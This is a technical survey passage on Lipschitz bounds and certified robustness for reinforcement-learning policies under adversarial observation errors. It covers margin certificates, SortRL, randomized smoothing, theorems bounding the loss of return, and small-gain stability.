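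Barbara and colleagues' pendulum has a torque limit of ±1 newton-metre, and one of their policies has L = 4. If the network's output is the torque itself, an error of ε = 0.11 changes it by at most 0.44. When the correct torque is 0.5, the policy applies between 0.06 and 0.94, so it still pushes in the right direction, but when the correct torque is 0.3, it may push the wrong way. In simulation this policy kept the pendulum upright under attacks of that size, with minor oscillations, but the limit of 0.44 alone does not prove that it would do so.

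With several motors, an ℓ2 bound limits the length of the whole change in the action. All of that change can fall on one motor, so the limit per motor is again Lε. But the bound can still rule out some failures that involve several motors at once. Suppose a robot has four motors with commands between −1 and 1, and Lε = 3. No command can change by more than 2, so the bound doesn't restrict any motor separately. But switching two motors from one extreme to the other is a change of length 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and switching three is a change of length 2√3 ≈ 3.46, so no error within ε can fully reverse more than two motors.

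A delayed reading is also a false observation. *STA* (2026), which studies delay attacks on the sensors of self-driving policies, assumes that the policy has a Lipschitz bound L but does not compute one. It derives that the action changes by at most L times the distance the sensor's reading has moved during the delay. For the pendulum with L = 4, a delay of 0.1 seconds at a steady 1 radian per second makes the angle wrong by 0.1 radians, so the torque changes by at most 0.4. At 5 radians per second the limit is 2, which is the motor's whole range. Barbara and colleagues tested a delay of 0.1 seconds and found that the policy with L = 4 still balanced the pendulum, while the policy without a bound did not.

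When an agent draws its action from a normal distribution centred on the network's output, the bound limits how far the centre moves. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses this to show that the probability of any event changes by at most Lε/(τ√(2π)), where τ is the standard deviation. For Lε = 0.44 and τ = 0.5, this limit is 0.35. For τ = 0.1 it is 1.76, which is vacuous because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The centre still moves by at most 0.44, but with so little randomness, a shift of that size means the distributions with and without the false observation hardly overlap.

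### The margin certificate

For a policy that takes the highest-scoring action from a list, the certificate of section 1 requires a margin above 2ε if an ℓ∞ error of size ε moves each score by at most ε. With a general bound L in the ℓ∞ norm, each score can move by Lε, so the choice is safe against every error smaller than

margin / (2L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.4 protects the choice against errors up to 0.2.

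For a bound in the ℓ2 norm, the scores cannot all move by Lε at once, because Lε limits the length of the whole vector of changes. The most harmful way to use that length is to split it evenly, lowering the best score by Lε/√2 and raising the runner-up by the same amount. The margin then shrinks by √2Lε, and the certified radius is

margin / (√2 L).

The same margin of 0.4 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.28, now measured as a Euclidean length. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, gives the rule for any ℓp norm, in which the radius is the margin divided by L × 2^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

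The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius doesn't change. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the network has a small known bound. Brau and colleagues show this on one picture with a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. Its margin is 10.2, yet changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 reduces the margin to zero. On the same picture, a network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

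A loose bound shrinks the certified radius in proportion to how much it overestimates the Lipschitz constant. If the proven bound is 10 and the true constant is 5, the certified radius is at most half the distance that the network can tolerate.

The policy can compute the certificate from its observation, without seeing the true state. If the observation's radius is larger than ε, every state within ε of it leads to the same action, including the true state. A controller can therefore check at each step, with one subtraction and one division, whether an error of size ε could have changed its decision.

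The certificate shows that the choice is stable, but not that it is good. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that is confidently wrong stays wrong throughout the certified region. Researchers in image classification therefore count only certified images that the network labels correctly. A control task has no correct labels to check against, so an agent that always takes the same action would get a perfect certification rate.

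The certificate also assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest score. Agents trained with PPO usually convert the scores into probabilities with softmax and sample an action from them. If there are only two actions and their scores differ by 0.4, their probabilities are about 60% and 40%. The certificate then guarantees that the first action remains more likely, but the agent takes the second action about 40% of the time even when its observations are exact.

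### Why an ℓ2 bound is expensive on images

With brightness scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an error of one level (1/255) in each of the 28,224 numbers of a typical Atari observation has an ℓ2 size of 0.66 (section 1). With an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound of L = 10, the margin must exceed √2 × 10 × 0.66, or about 9.3, to certify the action.

Training cannot always produce such a margin. Suppose a game shows a ball two pixels in size and 0.6 brighter than the background, and the right action depends on which of two places the ball occupies in the latest frame. The two observations differ by 0.6 in each of four pixel values, so they are 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 apart. Certified regions of radius 0.66 around them would overlap, and an observation in the overlap would need two different actions. No network can certify both decisions at that radius, whatever its L.

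The difficulty comes from the choice of norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.66 covers every error of one brightness level per pixel, but it also covers errors that concentrate the change on a few pixels and erase half the ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, the two observations are 0.6 apart, far more than the required radius of 1/255, or about 0.004. For a network with an ℓ∞ bound of 1, a margin of 2/255, about 0.008, is enough.

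### SortRL: a network that sorts

Nie and colleagues built a policy with such an ℓ∞ bound and called the method SortRL. An ordinary linear layer has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant equal to its largest row sum of absolute weights. Holding that sum at 1 turns each unit into something like an average over thousands of pixels, which blurs the details a game depends on. SortRL instead uses the layers of SortNet, an earlier network design. Each unit does the following:

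1. Add a trainable constant to each input.
2. Take absolute values.
3. Sort the results from largest to smallest.
4. Add them up with fixed weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on.

Nie and colleagues set ρ = 0.3, so the largest value gets 70% of the weight in the sum, the second 21% and the third 6.3%. Training changes only the constants.

None of the four steps can enlarge an ℓ∞ error. Adding a constant leaves differences unchanged, and taking absolute values never increases them. In the sorting step, if each number moves by at most ε, the k numbers that were largest are all still at least the old k-th largest value minus ε, so the k-th largest value falls by at most ε. By the same argument in reverse, it rises by at most ε. The weights are positive and add up to less than 1, so the final sum also moves by at most ε. A stack of such layers therefore has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 1.

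For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and −0.8 adds the constants 0.1 and 0 to get 0.6 and −0.8. It sorts the absolute values to 0.8 and 0.6 and returns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.6 = 0.686. If an attacker moves each input by 0.1 in the worst direction, the sorted values become 0.9 and 0.7, and the output rises by 0.091 to 0.777.

Sorting thousands of numbers for every unit is slow, so training instead keeps each number with probability 0.7 and takes the largest of those kept. This selects the largest number overall with probability 0.7 and the second largest with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so on average the result equals the weighted sum.

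### Training by imitation

Standard reinforcement learning does not work well on this network. Every layer returns a sum of absolute values, so its outputs start out positive, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. Subtracting each layer's average output fixes this without affecting the Lipschitz bound, but the average is hard to estimate during training because the observations change with the agent's behaviour.

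Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary network, the teacher, with a standard algorithm and no attacks. They record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then train the sorting network, the student, on this fixed dataset. A cross-entropy loss trains the student to give the teacher's action the highest score. When the student's highest-scoring action matches the teacher's but its margin is below a threshold θ, a hinge loss also pushes the margin up. Nie and colleagues set θ to 2ε for control tasks, which is the margin the certificate needs, and to 2.2ε for video games. The weight on imitation falls during training, so the student first learns to play and then to do so with larger margins.

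The hinge loss enlarges margins only at states in the dataset, which all come from the teacher's undisturbed episodes. Margins may be small at other states, but the certificate is still correct because it depends on the network's layers and the margin at the given state.

### SortRL's results

On four classic control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander), Nie and colleagues trained the SortRL student on 50,000 states from a PPO teacher. They then attacked both policies with a ten-step search for observation errors that change the action, with error sizes ε from 0 to 0.2 on normalised observations. SortRL generally got more reward than its teacher, especially for ε above 0.1. On MountainCar and LunarLander, it got slightly less reward than the teacher when not attacked. The comparison included no other robust method.

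The table gives the average score for four Atari games under attacks of up to 5/255 per pixel, and the share of SortRL's actions that the margin certificate covers at 1/255. The teachers were DQN agents, which learn a value for each action.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, 5/255 | Best earlier method, 5/255 | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
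| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 31,545 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.9 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100.0% |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,183 | 1,324 | 1,318 | 99.69% |

The best earlier method in each row is a version of RADIAL, the range-based training method from section 4. RADIAL fell further behind SortRL under stronger attacks with more steps or several random starts. On BankHeist at 5/255, its DQN version's score fell from 1,183 to 519, while SortRL's fell from 1,318 to 1,299. At 15/255, SortRL still scored 1,194, and the best competitor scored 962.

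BCL, a training schedule that raises the size of the attacks step by step, beat SortRL on RoadRunner at 5/255, where its best version scored 42,490 to SortRL's 39,924. On Freeway, the two were nearly level at 10/255 (33.4 and 33.1), and SortRL was ahead at 20/255 by 27.2 to 21.2.

On Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, SortRL scored 9.10 on its training levels at every attack size from 1/255 to 40/255, while PPO fell from 8.69 without attack to 2.94 at 40/255. An attack of 40/255 can change every pixel by 16% of the full brightness range. On new levels SortRL scored only about 4.7, and plain PPO also dropped, from 8.69 to 4.22, so much of what the student copied may be specific to its teacher's training levels.

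Nie and colleagues report certified shares only for errors of 1/255. The scores for larger errors come from attacks that all follow the network's gradient. A sorting layer passes most of the gradient through its largest input, which makes the network hard to train and could make it hard to attack for the same reason. A better test would use a learned attacker or, for errors of 5/255, count the margins above 10/255.

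If the certificate covers every decision in an episode at 1/255, an attack of that size cannot change the agent's actions or its score. With 99.69% coverage, an episode of 1,000 decisions contains about three uncertified ones, and an attack that changes even one of them can lead the game into states outside those used to compute the percentage. Full coverage at one error size also does not guarantee protection against larger errors. SA-DQN, a method that penalizes changes of action within a given error size, reached 100% coverage on Pong at 1/255, but its score at 5/255 was −19.75.

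Later work has not clearly overtaken SortRL. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports superior results for CAR-DQN, which changes the training objective and keeps an ordinary network. Usual training keeps the average error of the value estimates small, which can still leave large errors at a few observations, so CAR-DQN targets an approximation of the largest error instead. But the baselines the paper builds on are SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR, and SortRL had already matched or beaten all three at 5/255 on the four games in the table. The reported results therefore don't show whether CAR-DQN or SortRL is more robust. CAR-DQN's network is also not built to satisfy a Lipschitz bound.

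The same paper proves that the best policy without attack is also the best under attack, provided that every false observation has the same best action as the true state. The example with the two-pixel ball violates this condition at an ℓ2 radius of 0.66. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that violations are very rare in complex tasks at the error sizes researchers usually test.

### Who computes a certificate

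Many studies that use a Lipschitz bound never calculate what it guarantees for a particular decision. Barbara and colleagues trained networks under a fixed bound L and measured their robustness with attacks, as in the Pong experiment of section 2. The bounds are proven, so the researchers could have used the margins in the recorded games to compute a certified radius for every decision, but the paper gives none. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* computes a bound and proves that deleting weights from a network never raises it, but notes that the bound can be much higher than the policy's true sensitivity. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies a global bound to policies that learn from recorded demonstrations and focuses on the loss of reward.

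Published certificates can also be wrong. The radius is calculated by dividing by L, so underestimating L makes the radius too large. In the example of section 2, one round of power iteration left a five-layer network with a product of 1.93 where the designer expected 1, which would make every radius almost twice as large as the proof allows. Brau and colleagues describe published software for certified classifiers in which a formal check of the code found serious flaws. Because of these flaws, the program certified a model on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificate permits.

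SortRL has this kind of weakness on the video games, where Nie and colleagues added two ordinary linear layers after the sorting layers to make the network more expressive. These layers can enlarge an error. They limited the effect by propagating ranges through the two layers, but their published formula for the certified share still requires only a margin of at least 2ε. That condition is valid only if the linear layers also have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 1. Otherwise, the comparison has to use the propagated ranges.

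### Certificates for one observation at a time

The range calculation of section 4 gives a certificate for an ordinary network without a global bound. Take the steep ramp of section 1, −20x cut off at ±1, at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.01. The input lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so −20x lies between −10.2 and −9.8, and the action after the cut-off is exactly −1. The global bound allows a change of 0.2. At x = 0, both methods allow a change of 0.2. Range propagation takes little more computation than running the network, but the controller has to repeat it for each observation, and the ranges can be too wide to certify anything. An exact calculation is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, and Brau and colleagues judge that even the relaxed versions that solve an optimization problem are too slow for real-time use. The slope of the policy at the current observation takes less computation but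 is not a certificate, because the action can change abruptly a short distance away (section 4).

Randomized smoothing works with any network, including transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The controller adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of its observation, runs the policy on each copy and takes the most frequent action. If that action and the runner-up have probabilities p_A and p_B, ℓ2 errors up to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) cannot change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) certified decisions at 1,500 states with σ = 0.10 and 500 noisy copies per state, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 500 copies agree, this proves only that p_A is at least 0.986, so the certified radius cannot exceed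 0.22. Covering the 0.66 of the image example with 500 copies would require a σ of at least 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range, and the policy would have to play well despite that much noise. The certificate applies to the voting policy, which needs 500 runs of the network per decision, while a Lipschitz-bounded policy needs one. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of noise to certify the expected return of an episode rather than individual actions.

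## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees about the total reward

The reward lost to a false observation depends on how much the action changes, what the wrong action does to the system and how long the consequences last. A Lipschitz bound limits only the first of these, to Lε. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues prove a theorem that converts this limit into a limit on the lost return. The paper is about behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, but the theorem applies to policies trained by any method.

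### The theorem and its premises

The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect when it starts there. Suppose an attacker may change every observation by up to ε. According to the theorem, the value of any state then falls by at most

α × L × ε.

For a stochastic policy, which draws its action at random from a distribution,

α = Rmax / (1 − γ)².

For a deterministic policy, which always returns the same action for the same observation,

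α = (L_r + γ Rmax L_P / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

Both formulas require every reward to lie between 0 and Rmax, but they measure the change in the action differently. For a stochastic policy, L limits the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same action. For a deterministic policy, L limits the ordinary distance between two actions.

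The deterministic formula also assumes that the reward and the transition dynamics are Lipschitz. When the state and the action change by a combined distance d, the reward must change by at most L_r × d, and the distribution of the next state by at most L_P × d in total variation.

The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses the false observation from the current state alone, but an attacker that also used past states could do no more harm. Zhang and colleagues showed that finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's action is the false observation. Such a problem always has a best strategy that depends only on the current state.

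### Why the discount factor enters twice

The proof for stochastic policies has four steps:

1. Merge the attacker and the policy into one new policy, which acts in each state as the original policy would act on the false observation.
2. Follow the original policy with true observations. In each state it visits, compare the return from its action with the return from the merged policy's action, assuming that the attacker is active from the next step on. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, makes the total loss equal to the discounted sum of these differences.
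3. Limit each difference. The two action distributions disagree on at most a fraction Lε of the probability, and a wrong action can cost at most everything the agent could still earn, Rmax/(1 − γ).
4. Add up the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because an error can recur at every step, and the other because a single error can lose all later reward. The published proof equates the total variation distance with the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is actually twice that distance, but the result still holds because rewards are never negative. For deterministic policies, step 3 multiplies the largest change in the action, Lε, by the largest change in return per unit of action.

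The result goes back to 2020, when Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss is at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × max|R|

times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a state and at any permitted false observation. Their theorem contains no Lipschitz constant, and they used it to justify the training penalty of SA-PPO. Wu and colleagues added L and the case of deterministic policies. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the older factor is 19,802 and the newer one is 10,000. The older one is about twice as large because it also allows negative rewards, which doubles the range.

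For some tasks the theorem is nearly exact. Suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 per step as long as it takes the right action, and one wrong action ends its earnings for ever. If the attacker raises the probability of a wrong action from 0 to δ at each step, the robot loses

δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the loss is 9.1 out of a possible 100, and the theorem's upper bound is 10. So for small δ, no proof can give a much smaller bound without using more information about the task.

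The example also shows that Zhang and colleagues' constant is slightly too small under the usual definition of total variation, in which the distance never exceeds 1. If the robot gets −1 per step after its fall, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the loss is 0.079, but their bound is only 0.06. A factor of 2/(1 − γ)² would cover this case. At γ = 0.99 the two factors differ by only 1%.

### When the certificate is vacuous

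No policy can lose more than the maximum return, Rmax/(1 − γ). For stochastic policies, the theorem improves on this trivial limit only if

Lε < 1 − γ.

With γ = 0.99, a false observation may therefore change the probability of any action by less than one percentage point. The observation then has to change by more than 100ε before the policy can go from never taking an action to always taking it.

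Wu and colleagues tested a policy on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole by moving left or right and earns 1 per step. The policy network has a nominal Lipschitz bound of 10 on its scores. They multiply this by m²/2, where m is the number of actions, to get a bound of 20 on the action probabilities. At ε = 0.1, this bound allows the probabilities to change by up to 2, which is more than the largest possible total variation distance of 1. With γ = 0.99, the certified loss is 10,000 × 2 = 20,000, while the maximum return is 100.

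The certificate remains too weak even with tighter arithmetic. The factor m²/2 is far too high, because if no score changes by more than Δ, the probability of any event changes by at most Δ/2, however many actions there are. For CartPole, the change in probability is then at most 0.5, and the certified loss falls to 5,000. The formula for the robot on the ledge is also a valid limit for every task with rewards between 0 and 1, because the attacked agent earns the same rewards as the undisturbed one until its first changed action. This limit never exceeds the maximum return, but at δ = 0.5 it allows a loss of 99, so it guarantees a perfect policy a return of only about 1 out of 100.

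Lowering L until the theorem becomes informative would severely limit how the policy can respond to the state. At ε = 0.1 and with the factor of 1/2, the network's bound would have to be below 0.2. If two states differed only in the pole's angle, 0.2 radians to the left in one and 0.2 radians to the right in the other, the probability of pushing right could differ between them by at most 0.04. Both angles are close to the limits at which the episode ends. A smaller γ makes the condition easier to satisfy, but only because the return then covers a shorter future. At γ = 0.9 the condition is Lε < 0.1, and rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead contribute little to the return.

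*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* combines the factor of Zhang and colleagues with a Lipschitz bound for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the resulting certificate is informative only when Lε is below about 0.013. The paper also gives a sharper bound that averages over the visited states, although pruning (deleting weights) may not always improve it. It reports that pruning raises certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the normal return. Even a 25% reduction in the certified loss for CartPole would lower it only from 200 times the maximum return to 150 times.

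For tasks with few states, the theorem is unnecessary because Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the exact loss. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, then repeatedly updates each guess using the permitted false observation that leads to the lowest value, until the values settle. In their three-state example from section 1, the best policy's value falls from 100 to 0 under attack, while the random policy's stays at 50. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is 19,802 for the best policy and 0 for the random policy, because false observations never change the random policy's action distribution.

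### Deterministic physics violates a premise

Wu and colleagues also trained deterministic policies for three simulated robots. For these policies the conversion factor is m, the number of motors, because the network's bound applies to each motor command separately, while the theorem uses the length of the whole change in action. Hopper has three motors and a nominal network bound of 50, so at ε = 0.03 its action may change by up to 3 × 50 × 0.03 = 4.5. The two most distant actions are only 2√3 ≈ 3.46 apart, so this limit rules out no change in action, even before the theorem is used to bound the reward.

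A factor of √m is enough, and it lowers the limit for Hopper to 2.6. Each motor command can then still change by 1.5 out of a range of 2. The bound restricts Humanoid's actions more. Its nominal network bound is 5, so each command changes by at most 0.15 out of a range of 0.8.

The theorem limits the lost return only if L_P is finite, which it is not for any of the three robots. Their simulators compute the next state exactly from the current state and action, so any two different next states have a total variation distance of 1, however close together they are. If changing the action by 0.001 changes the next state, L_P must be at least 1,000, and if a change of 0.000001 does so, it must be at least 1,000,000.

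Random disturbances make L_P finite, but the certificate remains weak. Suppose the cart of section 1 moves by its action plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its reward lies between 0 and 1 with L_r = 1. Then L_P is about 4, and α is about 40,000 for γ = 0.99. The certificate is informative only if Lε is below 0.0025, which is a fortieth of the noise's standard deviation.

### Measuring how far the outcome moves

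Total variation depends only on whether two outcomes differ, not on how far apart they are. Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, takes that gap into account. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as the smallest average distance between paired points of two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. It is also called the earth mover's distance because it measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Two deterministic outcomes 0.001 apart have a transport distance of 0.001.

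Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, use this distance to limit how much worse an imitator performs than its expert. The loss is at most

L_Q / (1 − γ) × the average transport distance between their actions,

where L_Q limits how much the return changes per unit of change in the state and action. The proof also works for false observations, but the return function must then be that of the undisturbed policy. An attacker can choose very different false observations in two neighbouring states, so the merged policy may jump even if the original policy is smooth.

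With rewards that change by at most L_r and next states that change by at most L_p per unit of state and action, Maran and colleagues use the known result

L_Q = L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L)),

which requires γL_p(1 + L) < 1. The product L_p(1 + L) limits how much one step can stretch the gap between two nearby states when the policy reacts to the gap as well. Maran and colleagues call the condition very demanding and often unrealistic. With γ = 0.99 and Hopper's L = 50, every step would have to shrink the combined difference in state and action to less than 2% of its size.

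*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) separately bounds how a gap spreads through the state and through the action. The next state changes by at most L_s per unit of change in the state and L_a per unit of change in the action, so the condition becomes γ(L_s + L × L_a) < 1. This helps when the action has little influence on the next state. But the condition still adds the two effects, even when the policy uses its action to cancel the effect of the state.

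The cart shows how restrictive this condition is. Its next position is x + u, so L_s = L_a = 1, and for the policy u = −kx the condition becomes γ(1 + k) < 1. With γ = 0.99, k can be at most about 0.01. Yet two carts that start a distance d apart are |1 − k| × d apart after one step, so with k = 1 the gap closes in a single step.

If an engineer uses the growth rate of the closed loop, g = |1 − k|, in place of the sum, the condition becomes γg < 1. With reward −|x|, the value then changes by at most 1/(1 − γg) per unit of position, and the limit on the lost return is

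γkε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γg)).

The bound is 99ε for k = 1 and about 91ε for k = 0.1. These equal the worst losses in section 1. For k = 2 the bound is 19,800ε, which the attacker can reach by pushing the cart 2ε further from its target at every step. Doubling the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the worst loss by 200.

This limit is useful because it combines the policy with the physics. A Lipschitz bound on the policy alone does not give g, and even with a model of the physics, g has to be large enough for the two states that separate fastest. *DeepMDP* (2019) assumes a growth rate below 1/γ and calls this assumption relatively strong, but adds that trajectories may stay close together even when it fails.

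### When small differences grow

Maran and colleagues give an example in which the physics alone can make a proportional limit impossible. The state lies between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by 1.15, cut off at ±1. The reward equals the state, and there is only one action, so the policy's Lipschitz constant is 0. With γ = 0.75, the value changes by at most 7.27 per unit of state, which matches the formula. With γ = 0.9, γ × 1.15 exceeds 1, and the value function is infinitely steep at 0.

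The value function is still continuous. A gap of 0.001 takes about 49 steps to grow to 1, and by then each reward counts only 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.006 of its face value. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) bases its limit on the same trade-off between a growing gap and a shrinking discount weight. The change in value is therefore roughly proportional to d^0.75 for a small gap d, instead of d itself. (Maran and colleagues print 0.72 for this exponent, but their formula, −log γ / log(L_p(1 + L)), gives 0.75.)

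They prove that a limit of this kind holds for every smooth task and policy with bounded states and actions, and that no larger exponent works in general. But when the exponent is small, the limit hardly shrinks as the observation error shrinks. For L = 50, γ = 0.99 and physics with L_p = 1, the exponent is about 0.0026, so an error a thousand times smaller lowers the limit by less than 2%.

Adding random noise to the actions restores a proportional limit without any assumption about the physics. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the result of Maran and colleagues limits the loss to

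Rmax × Lε / (σ(1 − γ)²).

Zhang and colleagues also add noise to the actions of deterministic policies, because total variation is otherwise useless for such policies. The noise can lower the return, but Maran and colleagues found no significant drop in at least seven of nine combinations of task and training algorithm, even when σ approached the largest possible action. The limit still contains 1/(1 − γ)², so with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it is informative only if Lε is below 0.005.

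### The behaviour-cloning experiments

Wu and colleagues trained an expert for each of four tasks, recorded 100 episodes from each expert, and trained three kinds of policy to copy the experts' actions. The first was a plain network, and the second was a plain network trained with the SR²L penalty, computed at the most harmful nearby observation. The third, which the paper calls LipsNet, differs from the LipsNet of section 4. It rescales each layer's weights so that their largest row sum stays within a trainable limit, and the product of these limits is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

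LipsNet's training loss adds a penalty with weight 0.001 when this product exceeds a target, so the product can still end up above the targets of 50, 30, 5 and 10 in the table. The product after training is a valid bound, but the paper reports only the targets. The certificates calculated above therefore assume that the trained products did not exceed them.

The tests used three kinds of observation error. The first is random noise. The second comes from a separate network trained to change the policy's action as much as possible. The third, Robust Sarsa, estimates the return of each action from the finished policy's behavior, then searches for the false observation that leads to the lowest estimate. Zhang and colleagues invented it to attack policies without using the value network from training. The table gives average returns over 300 episodes, with ε = 0.1 for CartPole and 0.03 for the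 other tasks.

| Task | Policy | No error | Random | Trained attacker | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Plain | 3340 | 2087 | 889 | 1949 |
| Hopper | LipsNet, target 50 | 3330 | 2647 | 1094 | 2379 |
| Hopper | SR²L | 3182 | 1507 | 873 | 2087 |
| Walker2d | Plain | 4378 | 4370 | 1394 | 4377 |
| Walker2d | LipsNet, target 30 | 4370 | 4368 | 2268 | 4388 |
| Walker2d | SR²L | 4418 | 4347 | 1379 | 4405 |
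| Humanoid | Plain | 5399 | 5244 | 2348 | 5334 |
| Humanoid | LipsNet, target 5 | 5313 | 5313 | 3548 | 5302 |
| Humanoid | SR²L | 5449 | 5380 | 2430 | 5398 |
| CartPole | Plain | 483 | 480 | 195 | 186 |
| CartPole | LipsNet, target 10 | 473 | 474 | 301 | 207 |
| CartPole | SR²L | 440 | 400 | 235 | 177 |

LipsNet had the highest worst-case return on every task. Compared with the plain network, it improved this return by 23% on Hopper, 63% on Walker2d, 51% on Humanoid and 11% on CartPole, and its return without errors was at most 2% lower. The strongest attack still reduced its return to 67% of normal on Humanoid and 33% on Hopper.

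Each method had only four training runs per task, and the returns varied widely between episodes. On Walker2d, the plain network's worst-case return was 1394 (standard deviation 1551), and LipsNet's was 2268 (standard deviation 1689). The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, although LipsNet did better on all four tasks.

In the worst case, SR²L did slightly better than the plain network on Humanoid (2430 against 2348) and slightly worse on the other three tasks, even though its training uses the same kind of attacker as the strongest test on the three robots. These weak results may reflect the settings more than the method. Wu and colleagues list a single penalty weight of 0.1 for SR²L, but they tried several targets for LipsNet and chose one for each task. Targets that were too high left the policy as fragile as the plain network, and targets that were too low reduced the return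 when observations had no errors. Shen and colleagues' tests of SR²L, and the results for the similar SA-PPO in section 4, were much more favourable.

The true worst case may also be lower than the table suggests. Robust Sarsa barely affected Walker2d here, while in the tests of Zhang and colleagues it cut a plain PPO agent's return on that task from 4620 to 914. The agents and error sizes differ, so the attack may suit one agent better, but too little training of the attacker would also produce this difference. Wu and colleagues did not use a second reinforcement-learning agent as the attacker, which was the most damaging attack on PPO in section 4.

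### Why a policy can gain more than its certificate shows

LipsNet improved the return under attack on all four tasks, but its certificates were vacuous or did not exist. This can happen because the certificate assumes that the policy is as steep as its bound in every state, that each error points in the steepest direction, and that every wrong action can eliminate all future reward, as on the ledge. The actual loss depends on how steep the policy is in the states it visits and how well the system recovers.

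Lowering the bound probably makes the policy less steep in those states, even if the bound stays far too high to certify anything. In the Pong experiment of section 2, the search found that the Sandwich networks with L = 10 were about 100 times less steep than the plain network. That is still too steep for an informative certificate at most error sizes of interest, but an attacker can change the policy's output far less. Wu and colleagues did not measure the steepness of their trained policies, so this explanation is untested. Alternatively, the constraint may improve imitation at states missing from the recordings. On Hopper, LipsNet also did better than the plain network under random noise (2647 against 2087), which would fit either explanation.

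In many tasks, errors can also be corrected later, as with the k = 1 cart, which corrects each mistake at the next step. The total-variation theorem cannot account for this correction, because it assumes that any wrong action could be final. The transport limit with the closed-loop growth rate includes the correction and is exact for the cart.

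## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees about stability

Stability, like the loss of return, depends on the physics as well as the policy, so proving it from a Lipschitz bound also requires some knowledge of the plant (the system that the policy controls). If the plant is stable without any control, a single number describing it can be enough.

### The small-gain theorem

That number is the plant's gain Γ. Measure the energy of a signal as the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. Γ is then the largest possible ratio between the energy of the state and the energy of the actions that caused it, when the plant starts at rest. (Control papers usually write γ, which would clash with the discount factor.)

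A policy also has a gain, from its observations to its actions. If the policy has a Lipschitz bound L and returns 0 when the observation is 0, the length of its action is at most L times the length of the observation, so its gain is at most L. A policy that returns 0.1 on a zero observation has no finite gain, because its output energy keeps growing while its input energy stays at zero. Designers usually remove the constants b from the layers to rule this out.

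The small-gain theorem states that the loop is stable if

L × Γ < 1.

To see why, add an observation error v and a push w that acts on the plant in the same way as the action. Writing ‖·‖ for the energy of a signal, the two gains give

‖x‖ ≤ Γ(‖u‖ + ‖w‖) and ‖u‖ ≤ L(‖x‖ + ‖v‖).

Substituting the second into the first and solving for ‖x‖ gives

‖x‖ ≤ Γ(L‖v‖ + ‖w‖) / (1 − LΓ).

A disturbance is multiplied by at most LΓ each time it travels around the loop. If LΓ is below 1, the contributions from repeated trips have a finite sum. The formula also bounds the harm from false observations, but the bound can be large. With LΓ = 0.9, it allows the state to have nine times the energy of the observation error.

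The theorem uses the size of the policy's response but not its direction. Take the plant x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, which halves its state at each step without control. Its gain is 2, so the theorem requires L < 0.5. The policy u = −0.5x brings the state to zero in one step, as fast as any policy can, while u = +0.5x keeps the state where it is. Both have Lipschitz constant 0.5, so any condition that used only L would have to reject both. Policies of the form u = −kx are stable for every k between −0.5 and 1.5.

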